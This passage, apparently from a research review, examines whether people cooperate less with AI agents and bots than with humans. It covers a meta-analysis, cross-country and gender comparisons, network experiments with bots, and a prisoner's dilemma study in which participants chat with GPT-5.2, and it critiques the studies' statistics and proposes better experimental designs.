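The researchers sorted the responses into 23 types and expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative value here means less of the behaviour with an agent. Four of the types matter most for games:

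| Type of response | Examples | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | Sharing in dictator games | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | Moral acts and intentions, guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | Choices in games where each player must anticipate the other | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | Taking a risk on the partner | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

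A *g* of −0.65 means that the average person partnered with an agent was less generous than about 74 per cent of people with a human partner. For strategic economic behaviour the figure is 54 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean the partner made no difference.

### Where the prisoner's dilemma belongs

How these averages apply to social dilemmas depends on which type of response cooperation is. Zhou and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as voluntary action intended to help others. This covers sharing in the dictator game and arguably the second player's choice in the trust game, because the partner has already moved. The first player shows behavioural trust, which means accepting a risk in the hope that the partner will behave well. Strategic economic behaviour covers choices in which players anticipate each other's moves and weigh the results for both sides. The prisoner's dilemma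 fits this last type best, although cooperating in it is also a voluntary act that helps the partner.

The choice of heading makes a large difference. When people choose between two options, multiplying *g* by 1.81 gives the approximate change in log odds. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of cooperating with a human would therefore have a 46 per cent chance of cooperating with an agent if *g* is −0.09, but 24 per cent if it is −0.65.

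Neither average closely matches the results of the prisoner's dilemma experiments described earlier. On the same scale, the ten-point penalty in the 2019 experiment is about −0.23, and the drop that Karpus and colleagues found among Americans is −0.30. Harrell and Traeger's two results are −0.58 and −0.36. All four drops are smaller than the average for prosocial behaviour but larger than −0.18, the limit of the confidence interval for strategic behaviour.

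One possible reason is that the strategic category combines changes that cancel out. If people offer less to a machine in an ultimatum game but also reject fewer of its low offers, the average of the two could be close to zero even though the label changed both. However, the results in this category varied too little for very large effects to be common. Zhou and colleagues attribute 32 per cent of the variance to real differences between results and the rest to chance. With about 160 people in an average study, that would put most true effects between roughly −0.3 and 0.1. A ten-point penalty could be typical of prisoner's dilemmas without being visible in this average, but one as large as in Harrell and Traeger's first experiment would be unusual.

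They also calculated that the data on strategic behaviour were about four times as likely if the partner made no difference as if it made one. This is weaker evidence against a penalty than it sounds, because the calculation assumed that any effect had a 50% chance of being larger than 0.7, and a small drop is closer to no effect than to an effect of that size.

The results for trust and generosity support the view that people exploit machines they expect to cooperate. People took risks on agents about as readily as on humans, but gave them less and felt less moral concern for them. The economists' view gets less support, because participants rated agents as less competent than humans (*g* = −0.46), and people are unlikely to expect a less competent opponent to be an expert in game theory. But these ratings came from many settings besides games and often concerned physical robots. *Psychological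 and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, reported a gap in perceived competence of only −0.23 for on-screen agents. The gap was not significant when the human and the agent looked alike.

The same version reports that people found agents much less likeable than humans in the four studies that measured likeability in games (*g* = −0.83). But when the two sides' interests were opposed, people were more satisfied with the interaction if the other side was an agent (*g* = 0.49, six studies).

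### What the averages leave out

All these figures apply to pairs. Zhou and colleagues excluded groups and networks, so their review cannot show whether one machine among several people lowers cooperation.

The two clearest drops, in prosocial behaviour and moral engagement, also rest on fewer than ten studies each. The researchers did not test either for publication bias, because they ran that test only on outcomes with at least ten studies, and they did not search for unpublished work. If studies that found no difference were harder to publish, the true drop in generosity is smaller than the estimated −0.65.

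The review also does not show that the drop is the same everywhere. Zhou and colleagues report that no characteristic of the participants, including where they lived, had a robust influence on how people responded to agents. But they ran this analysis only for types of response whose results varied significantly between studies. This excluded prosocial behaviour, moral engagement and strategic behaviour, and with so few studies, the test for variation could easily have missed real differences. Fifty of the pooled studies took place in the United States, 18 in China, 12 in Japan, and none in Africa or South America.

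The researchers also did not compare studies by who received the agent's earnings, a factor that accounted for more than half of the gap in the experiment by von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the agents people now use most, and none of the generative AI studies the search found met the criteria. The averages are therefore a baseline for later experiments with language models.

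### Japan and the United States

Karpus and colleagues directly compared two countries, which the review could not do. In the summer of 2021 they recruited 600 people in Japan to play the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma once, and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier experiments. They translated the original instructions into Japanese and set the payments at a similar level. Before collecting data, they predicted that Japanese participants would also exploit the AI, though possibly less than Americans had.

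The first two columns show how often the Japanese participants cooperated. The last two show how much more or less each country's participants cooperated with the AI than with a human, in percentage points:

| | With a human | With the AI | Difference in Japan | Difference in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 68% | 79% | +11 | +4 |
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | −10 | −41 |
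| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | +1 | −13 |

Japanese participants' expectations in the prisoner's dilemma were also similar for humans and the AI, with 48 per cent expecting a human to cooperate and 45 per cent expecting the AI to. Among those who expected cooperation, 73 per cent cooperated with a human and 70 per cent with the AI.

The data from Karpus and colleagues cannot establish their abstract's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. The ten-point drop among Japanese second players was not significant, but it is as large as the penalty in the 2019 experiment. The confidence interval runs from about 27 points less cooperation with the AI to 5 points more. The researchers calculated that, if the effect they observed across the two games was real, they had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it.

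The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger, at least in the Trust game. Second players' odds of cooperating with the AI, relative to their odds of cooperating with a human, were 3.9 times as high in Japan as in the United States (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 10.6). In the prisoner's dilemma, the ratio among people who expected cooperation was 1.8 (interval 0.5 to 5.9), which is compatible with no difference between the countries.

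The two samples differed in more than country of residence. The Americans had played earlier and signed up through a different website. The Japanese sessions took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the researchers suspected had made people more cooperative in some of their American experiments. But a general rise in cooperation would not explain the result, because Japanese participants cooperated slightly less with humans than Americans did.

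### Feelings after exploiting a partner

After each game, participants rated six feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese participants felt much the same whether they had exploited a human or the AI. Americans reported average guilt of 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting the AI. After exploiting the AI, Japanese participants were also angrier (0.9 against 0.1), more disappointed (1.1 against 0.1) and less happy with the outcome (5.1 against 5.7) than Americans.

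Japanese participants were also angrier and more disappointed than Americans after exploiting a human, so part of this difference is not specific to AI partners. For guilt and disappointment, the gap between the countries was significantly wider when the partner was an AI than when the partner was human. The result for guilt weakened when Karpus and colleagues controlled for age, gender, religiosity and experience with economics (p = 0.072).

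These averages include only people who exploited their partner, which makes them hard to compare. Far fewer Americans exploited a human than the AI in the Trust game, and those who did were probably the least inclined to feel guilty. The American figures may therefore understate how much more guilt most people would feel about exploiting a human than an AI.

Karpus and colleagues suggest several explanations for the difference between the countries. They cite a study in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel fear, pleasure and pain, and more willing to judge them morally. Japanese participants may also care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be quicker to imagine a person who benefits from the AI's winnings. Nobody received those winnings in either country, and the instructions did not suggest that anybody would.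 The explanation about an imagined person is the easiest to test. If it is right, the gap between the countries should shrink when the instructions name a human recipient, because Americans would then have the same person in mind.

### Partners with a gender

The size of the drop can also depend on what else participants know about the partner. In Bazazi and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, partners were labelled as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Cooperation with human and AI partners differed by only three percentage points (p = 0.105 in the published version), but participants cooperated with 59 per cent of female partners and 40 per cent of male partners, a gap of 19 points.

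People defected on male and female partners for different reasons. When they defected on a male partner, they expected him to defect too in 82 per cent of cases. In 49 per cent of defections on a female partner, they expected her to cooperate, so they were exploiting her. Both patterns appeared with human and AI partners.

The machine penalty was significant only for partners with a female label (p = 0.038), and it would not be significant after correcting for testing four labels. Male participants cooperated with 48 per cent of humans and 43 per cent of AIs, while female participants cooperated with 53 and 52 per cent. The difference between a five-point drop and a one-point drop could easily be due to chance here, so it is not good evidence that only men penalise machines. Karpus and colleagues also found no systematic effect of gender in either of their countries.

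Given the findings on gender, some of the machine penalty in experiments that call a partner simply "AI" could be distrust of men, if participants imagine the partner as male. Bazazi and colleagues cite research in which people typically perceived ChatGPT as male. Distrust of men cannot explain how American second players behaved in the Trust game, but it might contribute to the drop in games where players have to guess the partner's move.

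### A comparison that would settle the question

To find out how general the drop is, researchers would have to run the same set of games in several countries at the same time, with the same program and the same labels. The set should include the dictator game and both roles in the trust game, to measure concern and trust separately, and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, to show how much of any change in concern or trust carries over to a social dilemma. Researchers should tell half the participants in each country that a person receives the machine's earnings, and the other half that nobody does.

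Comparing Japan and the United States would be a natural start, but it couldn't show which of their many differences matters. A wider comparison could include places where beliefs about robots vary more independently of wealth and familiarity with technology. Karpus and colleagues cite a survey of 1,506 studies that found cooperation between people varies little across 70 societies, so the wider comparison would also have a fairly stable baseline.

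Such a project would need far more participants than the existing studies had. Detecting a ten-point difference between two countries' penalties would require nearly 800 people under each label in each country, a total of more than 3,000 for a single game. Karpus and colleagues had about 100 in each group.

The drop would not depend on local beliefs about who loses if people in every country gave less to machines even when a person received the money. But if the drop disappeared in most countries once a person stood to lose, much of the drop in earlier experiments would have come from instructions that did not say who received the money.

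## Whether the drop appears in networks of people and bots

The averages from Zhou and colleagues cover only pairs. Hirokazu Shirado, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has run three experiments with different colleagues in which people and bots shared a network. Each included a condition in which people were told which players were bots, and none found that telling them had a significant effect. These players could see what each neighbour did, unlike the participants in Mutzner and colleagues' groups, who saw only an anonymous total. But the experiments were small when measured by the number of networks rather than the number of people, and in two of the three a player could not treat a bot differently from human neighbours.

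### Colour coordination

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, placed 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 nodes. Each group's task was to colour the network so that no two linked players had the same colour. Players could switch between green, orange and purple at any time, but saw only their own colour and those of their neighbours. Everyone in a group could earn the same bonus of up to $3, which shrank over time and reached zero after five minutes.

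A group can get stuck in this game even if every player acts sensibly. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Any colour either picks will clash with a neighbour's, so neither can improve matters alone. Someone has to accept a worse position for a moment so that others can rearrange their colours.

Shirado and Christakis designed bots that would sometimes do this. Three bots took the place of three people, and every 1.5 seconds each bot followed these steps:

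1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below the bot's noise level, pick one of the three colours at random.
3. Otherwise, switch to the colour that is least common among the bot's neighbours, or stay put if the bot already has it.

The bots had noise levels of 0, 10 or 30 per cent and held the best-connected, least-connected or random positions in the network. Of these nine combinations, only the best-connected bots with 10 per cent noise helped groups do significantly better than people alone (p = 0.015). The median solution time was 103.1 seconds with these bots and 232.4 seconds without bots. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games within five minutes, while groups of people alone solved 20 of 30. The bots also changed how people played with one another, as clashes that nobody could fix alone took up less time even on links between people who had no bot as a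 neighbour.

The participants in these sessions did not know about the bots. To test visible bots, the researchers recruited another 340 people and reused the 20 networks in which central bots had 10 per cent noise. A "B" marked each bot on its neighbours' screens, but players still did not know how the bots would behave. The researchers report a solution time of 153.4 seconds with visible bots and 103.1 seconds with hidden bots, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.435).

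The article's supplement calls both figures means, but its own table gives 103.1 as a median. If unsolved games count as 300 seconds, the mean session time in that table is about 127 seconds with hidden bots and 207 seconds without bots. Labelling the bots therefore slowed groups by about 26 seconds if 153.4 is a mean, or about 50 seconds if it is a median. Either way, labelled bots saved between 60 and 70 per cent as much time as hidden bots.

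Some players did change their strategy when they could see the bots, but not all in the same direction. One player wrote, "I tried to work with the non-bots more", explaining that the bots seemed to know roughly what they were doing. Another began switching colours continually so that the bots could find a colour that suited their other neighbours. If such changes offset one another, they would not show up in a group's solution time.

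### Bots that help people leave defectors

The colour game is a common-interest game, but Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment used the social dilemma described earlier, in which a cooperator pays 5 cents per neighbour and each neighbour receives 10 cents. Sixteen people played for 30 rounds. At the start, each had an average of 4.4 human neighbours, plus one bot neighbour in the sessions with bots.

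After each round, the software picked 5 per cent of all pairs of people at random and let one member of each pair cut or form a link with the other. Three types of bot provided extra chances of this kind, which the person could refuse:

- A random bot offered its neighbour the chance to cut or form a link with someone picked at random.
- An engaged bot offered its neighbour a new link to someone who had just cooperated.
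- A disengaged bot offered its neighbour the chance to cut a link to someone who had just defected.

These bots always cooperated themselves. The table shows the share of people who cooperated in the first and last rounds:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random bots | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Engaged bots | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Disengaged bots | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated every time or played tit-for-tat, but offered no changes to the network, did not stop the usual decline.

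The payoffs help explain why the disengaged bots worked. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour receives 40 cents, pays 25 and keeps 15. Cutting the link to the defector reduces the payment to 20 cents, so the cooperator keeps 20, while the defector loses 10 cents a round. As people cut these links, cooperators became linked mainly to one another and eventually earned more than defectors. Engaged bots instead gave defectors new cooperators to exploit.

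Some of the rise from 60.4 to 79.4 per cent may be chance, because the sessions with disengaged bots happened to start about eight points below the average for all conditions. But by the last round these sessions were 43 points above the groups with no bots, a gap far too large for a low start to explain.

In the visible-bot condition, players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. Eight groups played under this condition, all with disengaged bots. Shirado and Christakis conclude that the bots were no less effective when players knew about them. Their evidence is a graph of these eight sessions beside the eight with hidden bots, but they report no test of the difference. Other researchers could run that test, because Shirado has published the code and the raw data from the sessions in *Bot Cooperation Experiment Dataset* (2020).

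Unsurprisingly, people accepted help from a labelled bot in this game. They could see that the other person had just defected and that cutting the link saved them money, so they didn't have to trust the bot or care about it to see that the offer was good.

In a second experiment, with 128 people in eight networks, a single bot with five links also raised cooperation. It cut its links to neighbours who had defected and linked to people who had cooperated. It then offered its cooperating neighbours the chance to drop any defectors or, if they had none, to gain another cooperator. *A new sociology of humans and machines* describes this bot as "overt", but Shirado and Christakis revealed the bots only in the condition with 16 of them.

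### Stingy and reciprocal bots

The third experiment let players treat each neighbour differently. Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, arranged five players in a line, so the two at the ends had only one neighbour. In each of ten rounds, every player had 30 units to give away and could divide them between neighbours as they liked. A unit was worth nothing to the player who held it and half a cent to a neighbour who received it.

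If the five players in the line settle into exclusive pairs, one has no partner. In the researchers' model, the players next to the ends always find a partner, because each has a neighbour who can pair with nobody else. The central player finds one 75 per cent of the time, and each end player 62.5 per cent of the time.

One bot replaced a person at the centre, at an end or next to an end. A stingy bot never gave anything. A reciprocal bot divided its 30 units equally among its neighbours in the first round. After that, it divided them in proportion to what each neighbour had given it in the previous round. For example, if one neighbour had given it 15 units and the other 5, it gave them 22.5 and 7.5.

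A stingy bot in the centre left the four people to form two pairs and raised their average satisfaction from 0.59 to 1.10 on a scale from −3 to 3. The end players gained most. But when a stingy bot was next to an end, the person at that end had no other neighbour, and average satisfaction fell from 0.35 to −0.16. Both results were barely significant, even with one-sided tests (p = 0.044 and 0.049). Reciprocal bots raised satisfaction when they were next to an end but otherwise made no significant difference to it.

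Participants in the main experiment did not know about the bots. Shirado and colleagues then ran another 32 networks, with 128 people, in which the label "bot" marked the program:

| | Hidden bot | Labelled bot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal bot: units each person received | 227.9 | 247.7 | 0.355 |
| Reciprocal bot: satisfaction | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.831 |
| Stingy bot: units each person received | 204.8 | 209.2 | 0.771 |
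| Stingy bot: satisfaction | 1.10 | 1.05 | 0.852 |

None of these differences was significant. But the comparison covers only what people received and how they felt, not what they gave to the bot, which is where a machine penalty would appear. The reciprocal bot was easy to exploit because it gave away all 30 units however little it received. If both neighbours had given it a single unit, it would still have given each of them 15.

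A machine penalty could have raised people's earnings in this game if they gave one another some of the gifts they would otherwise have given the bot. People with a labelled reciprocal bot received about 20 units more than those with a hidden one. This difference may well be due to chance, but it is at least as consistent with a penalty as with equal treatment.

### What the null results can rule out

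All 17 people in a colour game with bots share one solution time, so the visible-bot condition produced 20 results, not 340. In the other two games, each person's choices are recorded separately, but neighbours react to one another, so their choices are not independent. If one group happens to start with several defectors, the whole group may stop cooperating whatever the label. Researchers should therefore compare networks, or use a statistical model that allows for the differences between them.

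With *n* networks in each condition, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors:

smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

For 20 networks, this is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The next table applies the formula to all three experiments, with a small correction for the small samples. The last column is approximate and uses the variation between networks in the published results.

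| | Networks in each condition | Detectable difference | In the units of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour coordination | 20 | 0.9 standard deviations | 90 seconds |
| Public goods | 8 | 1.5 standard deviations | 19 percentage points |
| Resource sharing | about 16 | 1.0 standard deviation | 45 units per person |

In the colour game, the hidden bots saved an average of about 80 seconds. The researchers could have reliably detected an effect of the label only if it had eliminated that whole benefit. If 153.4 seconds is a mean, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the label's effect runs from 38 seconds faster to 91 seconds slower. Shirado and Christakis also compared matched pairs that used the same networks, which can be more precise because some networks are harder to colour than others, and found no significant difference (p = 0.507).

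Another result from the same experiment shows that medians from 20 games can establish little. Groups with bots in the least-connected positions and 30 per cent noise had a median solution time of 71 seconds, the shortest of any condition. That was 160 seconds shorter than the median for people alone, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.285), partly because six of the 20 groups never finished. A gap of 50 seconds could therefore easily be real and still not reach significance.

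The 19-point figure for the public goods game is nearly twice the ten-point penalty in the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment. It is also optimistic, because it uses the variation between groups in the first round, before people have influenced one another, and groups that start out alike often diverge later.

Another problem with the sharing experiment is that its figures for the visible-bot condition make sense only if Shirado and colleagues counted each person as a separate observation, although their main analysis compared networks. With the reciprocal bot, the gap of 19.8 units equals 0.173 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 114 units. The standard error with a hidden bot was 15.4, which implies (114 ÷ 15.4)² ≈ 55 observations, but there were only about 16 networks. Counting people this way treats four people who were exchanging gifts as independent. A comparison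 of networks would probably have been almost as precise, since averaging over a network removes the large differences between positions, but it could have missed a change of a fifth in what people received.

None of the three experiments shows a collapse when people learn which players are bots, but they are too small to rule out a drop as large as those in many two-person games.

Two earlier experiments described in *A new sociology of humans and machines* do not fill this gap, because their results come from comparing groups with bots to groups without them, which does not isolate the effect of the label. In one, by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups with identifiable bots did no better than groups of people. In the other, by Kirchkamp and Nagel, participants knew that some players were artificial but not which ones. The bots' direct neighbours cooperated slightly more, but the network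 as a whole did not improve significantly.

### Why a network might blunt the label

A network could also weaken the machine penalty. The simplest reason is that players may share a goal, as they do in the colour game. A player who refuses to work with a bot there delays everyone's bonus, including their own. The bot label can affect play in that game only by changing how competent people think the bot is.

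Gächter (2017), in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, a commentary on the colour experiment, suggests making the game less harmonious by also rewarding players for matching well with their own neighbours, so that some would be unwilling to give up a good position for the group. A player might then have to accept a personal loss to help a neighbour, and would have a reason to care whether that neighbour was a bot.

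In the 2020 public goods game, individual and group interests did conflict, but anyone who defected on a bot to save 5 cents also had to defect on every human neighbour. As before, let *a* be the weight a player gives to another person's earnings relative to their own, and suppose that the player gives a bot's earnings no weight at all. With *k* neighbours, of whom *b* are bots, cooperating costs 5*k* cents and gives the human neighbours 10(*k* − *b*) cents. If the player ignores later rounds, cooperating is worthwhile only if

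*a* > *k* / [2(*k* − *b*)]

A player with five human neighbours needs an *a* above 0.5 to cooperate. The threshold rises to 0.625 if one of the five is a bot and to 2.5 if four are. If all five are bots, no value of *a* is high enough. With one bot and four human neighbours, the same indifference that would end cooperation in a one-shot game with a machine therefore affects only players with an *a* between 0.5 and 0.625.

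The ten-point penalty in the 2019 experiment leads to a similar estimate. If each neighbour counts equally in a player's decision, one bot among 5.4 neighbours would lower cooperation by less than two points. The visible-bot condition had eight groups, too few to reveal such a small drop.

Human neighbours also give selfish players a reason to cooperate, because they can see a defection and cut the link. The disengaged bots gave them more chances to cut links. This threat works much like the punishments that Makovi and colleagues tested in public goods groups, and it remains whether or not a player cares about the bot.

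In the sharing game, players could single out the bot, but they had no reason to be selfish because the units they kept were worthless. Labelling the bot could affect only how players divided their gifts between a bot and a human neighbour, or whether they bothered to give everything away. Neither appears in the published comparison of labelled and hidden bots.

### Choosing teammates and partners

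If people in networks lack opportunities to treat bots differently, labeling the bots should matter more when people can choose whom to work with or what to offer. Van Wissen, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *Human-agent teamwork in dynamic environments*, studied a fast-paced game in which people had only partial information. Participants formed teams by negotiating how to divide the reward for completing a group task. They offered agents smaller shares than they offered people.

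A proposer might offer an agent less because they care less about it, or because they expect a program to accept any share above zero, as a calculating player would. The offers that Van Wissen and colleagues observed fit both the exploitation view and the economists' view. They still show that people in a mixed group may treat an agent differently when they deal with each teammate separately.

The best evidence with language models comes from *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 975 participants. Humans and bots competed to be chosen as partners in small mixed groups, where they could communicate before choosing. The bots behaved more prosocially than the humans, and their language was distinguishable from human language. But people did not prefer the bots when their identity was hidden, because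 they mistook bots' behaviour for humans' and humans' for bots'.

When people knew which players were bots, they chose the bots less often at first, which looks like a machine penalty. But the label also let people learn which type of player behaved well, and the bots gradually outcompeted the humans.

In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the effect of the label did not change significantly over 50 rounds. One possible reason is that participants in that experiment had a single partner throughout, so they could respond to its moves without learning anything about bots in general. In the partner selection game, the label helped people predict how other bots would behave and decide whom to pick next. Another possible reason is that S++ punished defection and sometimes gave up on cooperation, while Jiang and colleagues' bots were more consistently generous than the people they competed with.

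Their result also complicates the exploitation view. People may seek out a generous bot because they value its cooperation, or because they expect to take advantage of it. Telling these motives apart requires a record of how people treat the bot after choosing it, not just how often they choose it.

### Language-model agents in larger groups

Several recent experiments put language models into larger groups, but most vary how the agents behave or how many there are, not what people know about them. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) compared networks of people with networks in which half the nodes were agents running Grok, xAI's model. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of agents from none to 75 per cent, but only six of its 127 human participants were in the groups with the most agents.

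Other experiments withheld labels. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes teams of three that ranked items for survival, discussed an ethical dilemma or wrote creatively. Participants did not know that a teammate might be an AI, and only at the end did they guess which ones were. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), everyone learned beforehand that AI agents might take part, including people in all-human groups. This warning keeps suspicion similar across the groups, but the experiment cannot show how people would respond if they knew which participant was a machine.

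The second experiment in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) compared the same bot with and without an AI label. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. A bot called Alex contributed arguments the group had not yet considered, and in some groups its name included "AI Moderator" or "AI Participant". The bot still broadened the discussion when people knew it was an AI. But participants could use Alex's arguments without giving anything up, so using them is more like accepting a useful offer from a disengaged bot than cooperating with a machine at one's own expense.

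These experiments did not test an important case, in which people and labelled language-model agents share a network, cooperation is costly, and players can cooperate with some neighbours but not others.

### Designing a better test

Repeating the 2020 visible-bot condition with more networks would be a poor way to look for the penalty. Given the variation that Shirado and Christakis observed in the first round, researchers would need about 27 networks in each condition to detect a ten-point drop. But if one bot among 5.4 neighbours causes a drop of less than two points, they would need about 750 networks in each condition, or some 12,000 people.

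It would be more efficient to let players choose separately for each neighbour, which Shirado and Christakis say their experiment did not explore. Researchers could then compare how the same person treats labelled bots and human neighbours in the same round. They should let players choose separately in half of the networks, require a single choice for all neighbours in the other half, and hide the labels in half of each group. If the single choice weakens the label's effect, people should cooperate less with labelled bots when they choose separately, while the label should make little difference when they make a single choice.

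Experiments should also vary how many of each player's neighbours are bots, from one to all of them. In the model above, the level of concern needed for cooperation rises from 0.625 to 2.5 when the number of bots among five neighbours rises from one to four, so the penalty should grow quickly as bots replace human neighbours. If cooperation stays the same even among people surrounded by labelled bots, dilution cannot be the explanation.

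Researchers could isolate the label's effect without deceiving anyone by using identical bots, labelling only some of them, and telling players that unlabelled neighbours may be people or bots. This design would probably understate the penalty, because players would suspect that any unlabelled neighbour might be a bot. The instructions should also state who receives the bots' earnings.

Such an experiment should measure both how people treat each bot and how much the whole network cooperates. People might give less to labelled bots while overall cooperation stays the same, so measuring only overall cooperation could miss the penalty. If people treated labelled and unlabelled bots alike even when they could single them out, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of a few points, that would be much stronger evidence that the penalty occurs mainly in two-person games.

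## Whether conversation, sanctions or the agent's character removes the drop

In most experiments that found a machine penalty, people could not talk with their partner, reward it or fine it. If the penalty comes from a fixed dislike of machines, it should persist when players get these options. In the 2019 experiment, advice to treat the bot as if it were human had no effect. Later researchers changed what the agent or the players could do, and some found that people cooperated with machines as much as with each other. Yasseri and colleagues likewise conclude that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation and that much depends on the norms and incentives around it.

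A remedy can raise cooperation with machines without closing the gap between human and machine partners. Suppose people cooperate with humans 50 per cent of the time and with machines 40 per cent of the time, and a chat raises these figures to 80 and 70. The gap is still ten points. To test whether a remedy closes the gap, researchers need four groups of participants, covering both kinds of partner with and without the remedy. Several of the best-known experiments lack at least one of these groups.

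### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment with 234 people at two British university laboratories between March and June 2026. Each participant played seven supergames of the prisoner's dilemma. Those who played GPT-5.2 knew that their partner was an AI chatbot, and they met a fresh copy of it, with no memory of earlier games, in each supergame. The last column shows how often participants cooperated over all rounds:

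| Partner | Chat | Participants | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round of each supergame | 72 | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one. The effect appeared in the opening round, where cooperation was 58 per cent without a chat and 92 per cent with one. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened with cooperation, whether or not it had chatted, so the increase came from the people. Players who wanted to cooperate had to guess whether their partner would, unless they had chatted, in which case the two usually had an understanding and GPT-5.2 kept to it.

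Anwar and Georgalos had no group in which people played one another without chatting, so they use data from a 2024 experiment by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, in which pairs of people played a game with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round. Those people cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds without chat, 79 per cent after one chat and 90 per cent with a chat before every round. Chatting before every round rather than once therefore raised cooperation by about 11 percentage points between people, but by almost nothing with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to restore cooperation after a defection, and that these chats added little with GPT-5.2 because it rarely defected.

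They also warn against comparing cooperation levels across the two studies. In the earlier experiment, the software misreported one move in ten and paid players according to the reported moves, which makes cooperation riskier. Yet people who chatted before every round cooperated more there (90 per cent) than in the new experiment (76 per cent). If two groups of people can differ by 14 points under such similar rules, a comparison across studies cannot reliably detect a ten-point drop in cooperation with machines.

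The comparison between GPT-5.2 and a human partner avoids this problem because both groups belong to the new experiment. With a chat before every round, participants cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with a person over the whole experiment (p = 0.051), but only 3 points more in the last three supergames (p = 0.562). These p-values imply 95 per cent confidence intervals from about zero to 17 points in the AI's favour over the whole experiment, and from 7 points against it to 13 in its favour in the last three supergames, so a ten-point penalty is unlikely in either case.

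The label may still have made participants more reluctant to cooperate, because GPT-5.2's steady cooperation could have outweighed that reluctance. The groups also differed in smaller ways. Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 were in Lancaster and had 120 seconds per chat, to allow for the software's delays, while those who chatted with a person were in Birmingham and had 40 seconds.

Anwar and Georgalos go further and write that the machine penalty disappears with communication. But their experiment had no group that played humans without chat, so it cannot show that there was a penalty to remove. They point out that participants without chat often defected on an AI that had opened cooperatively, as the exploitation view predicts. Those participants might have defected just as often on a cooperative human. The only human pairs available for comparison, from Dvorak and Fehrler, cooperated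 less with one another than participants did with the silent AI.

### Unconditional cooperation, promises and threats

Although overall cooperation was similar with both kinds of partner, people may have played differently with each. Anwar and Georgalos tested this with a statistical model in which every participant follows one of six strategies but occasionally slips. The model finds the mix of strategies that makes the observed choices most likely. These are the estimated shares for the four most common strategies:

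| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |

When players chatted before every round, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat with a human partner and unconditional cooperation with GPT-5.2. This is the opposite of what you would expect if people were more suspicious of machines or keener to exploit them.

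However, the model can distinguish these strategies only after someone has defected, because until then a person who always cooperates makes the same moves as one who plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Only 16 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, compared with 28 per cent of rounds between people. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the human had defected first in 95 per cent of cases, so participants seldom had to decide how to respond to an unprovoked defection by the AI. The difference in tit-for-tat is statistically clear (p = 0.001), but the difference in unconditional cooperation is not (p = 0.062). The evidence that people played tit-for-tat less with GPT-5.2 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they would have cooperated with it whatever it did.

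Anwar and Georgalos also compared what players wrote with what they did next. Some players promised to cooperate as long as their partner did. When the partner did cooperate, these players kept their promise 94 per cent of the time in the group with one chat and 98 per cent of the time in the group that chatted before every round. In the group with repeated chat, there were 108 cases in which a player threatened to punish defection and the partner then defected. The player carried out the threat in only half of them. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises but often bluff when they threaten.

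That conclusion is doubtful because these figures combine messages from people with messages from GPT-5.2. When participants could chat before every round, only about 14 of their 849 contributions contained a threat, so GPT-5.2 must have made at least 94 of the 108 threats. It also made nearly all of the conditional promises. The pattern of kept promises and empty threats therefore mainly describes how the AI behaved.

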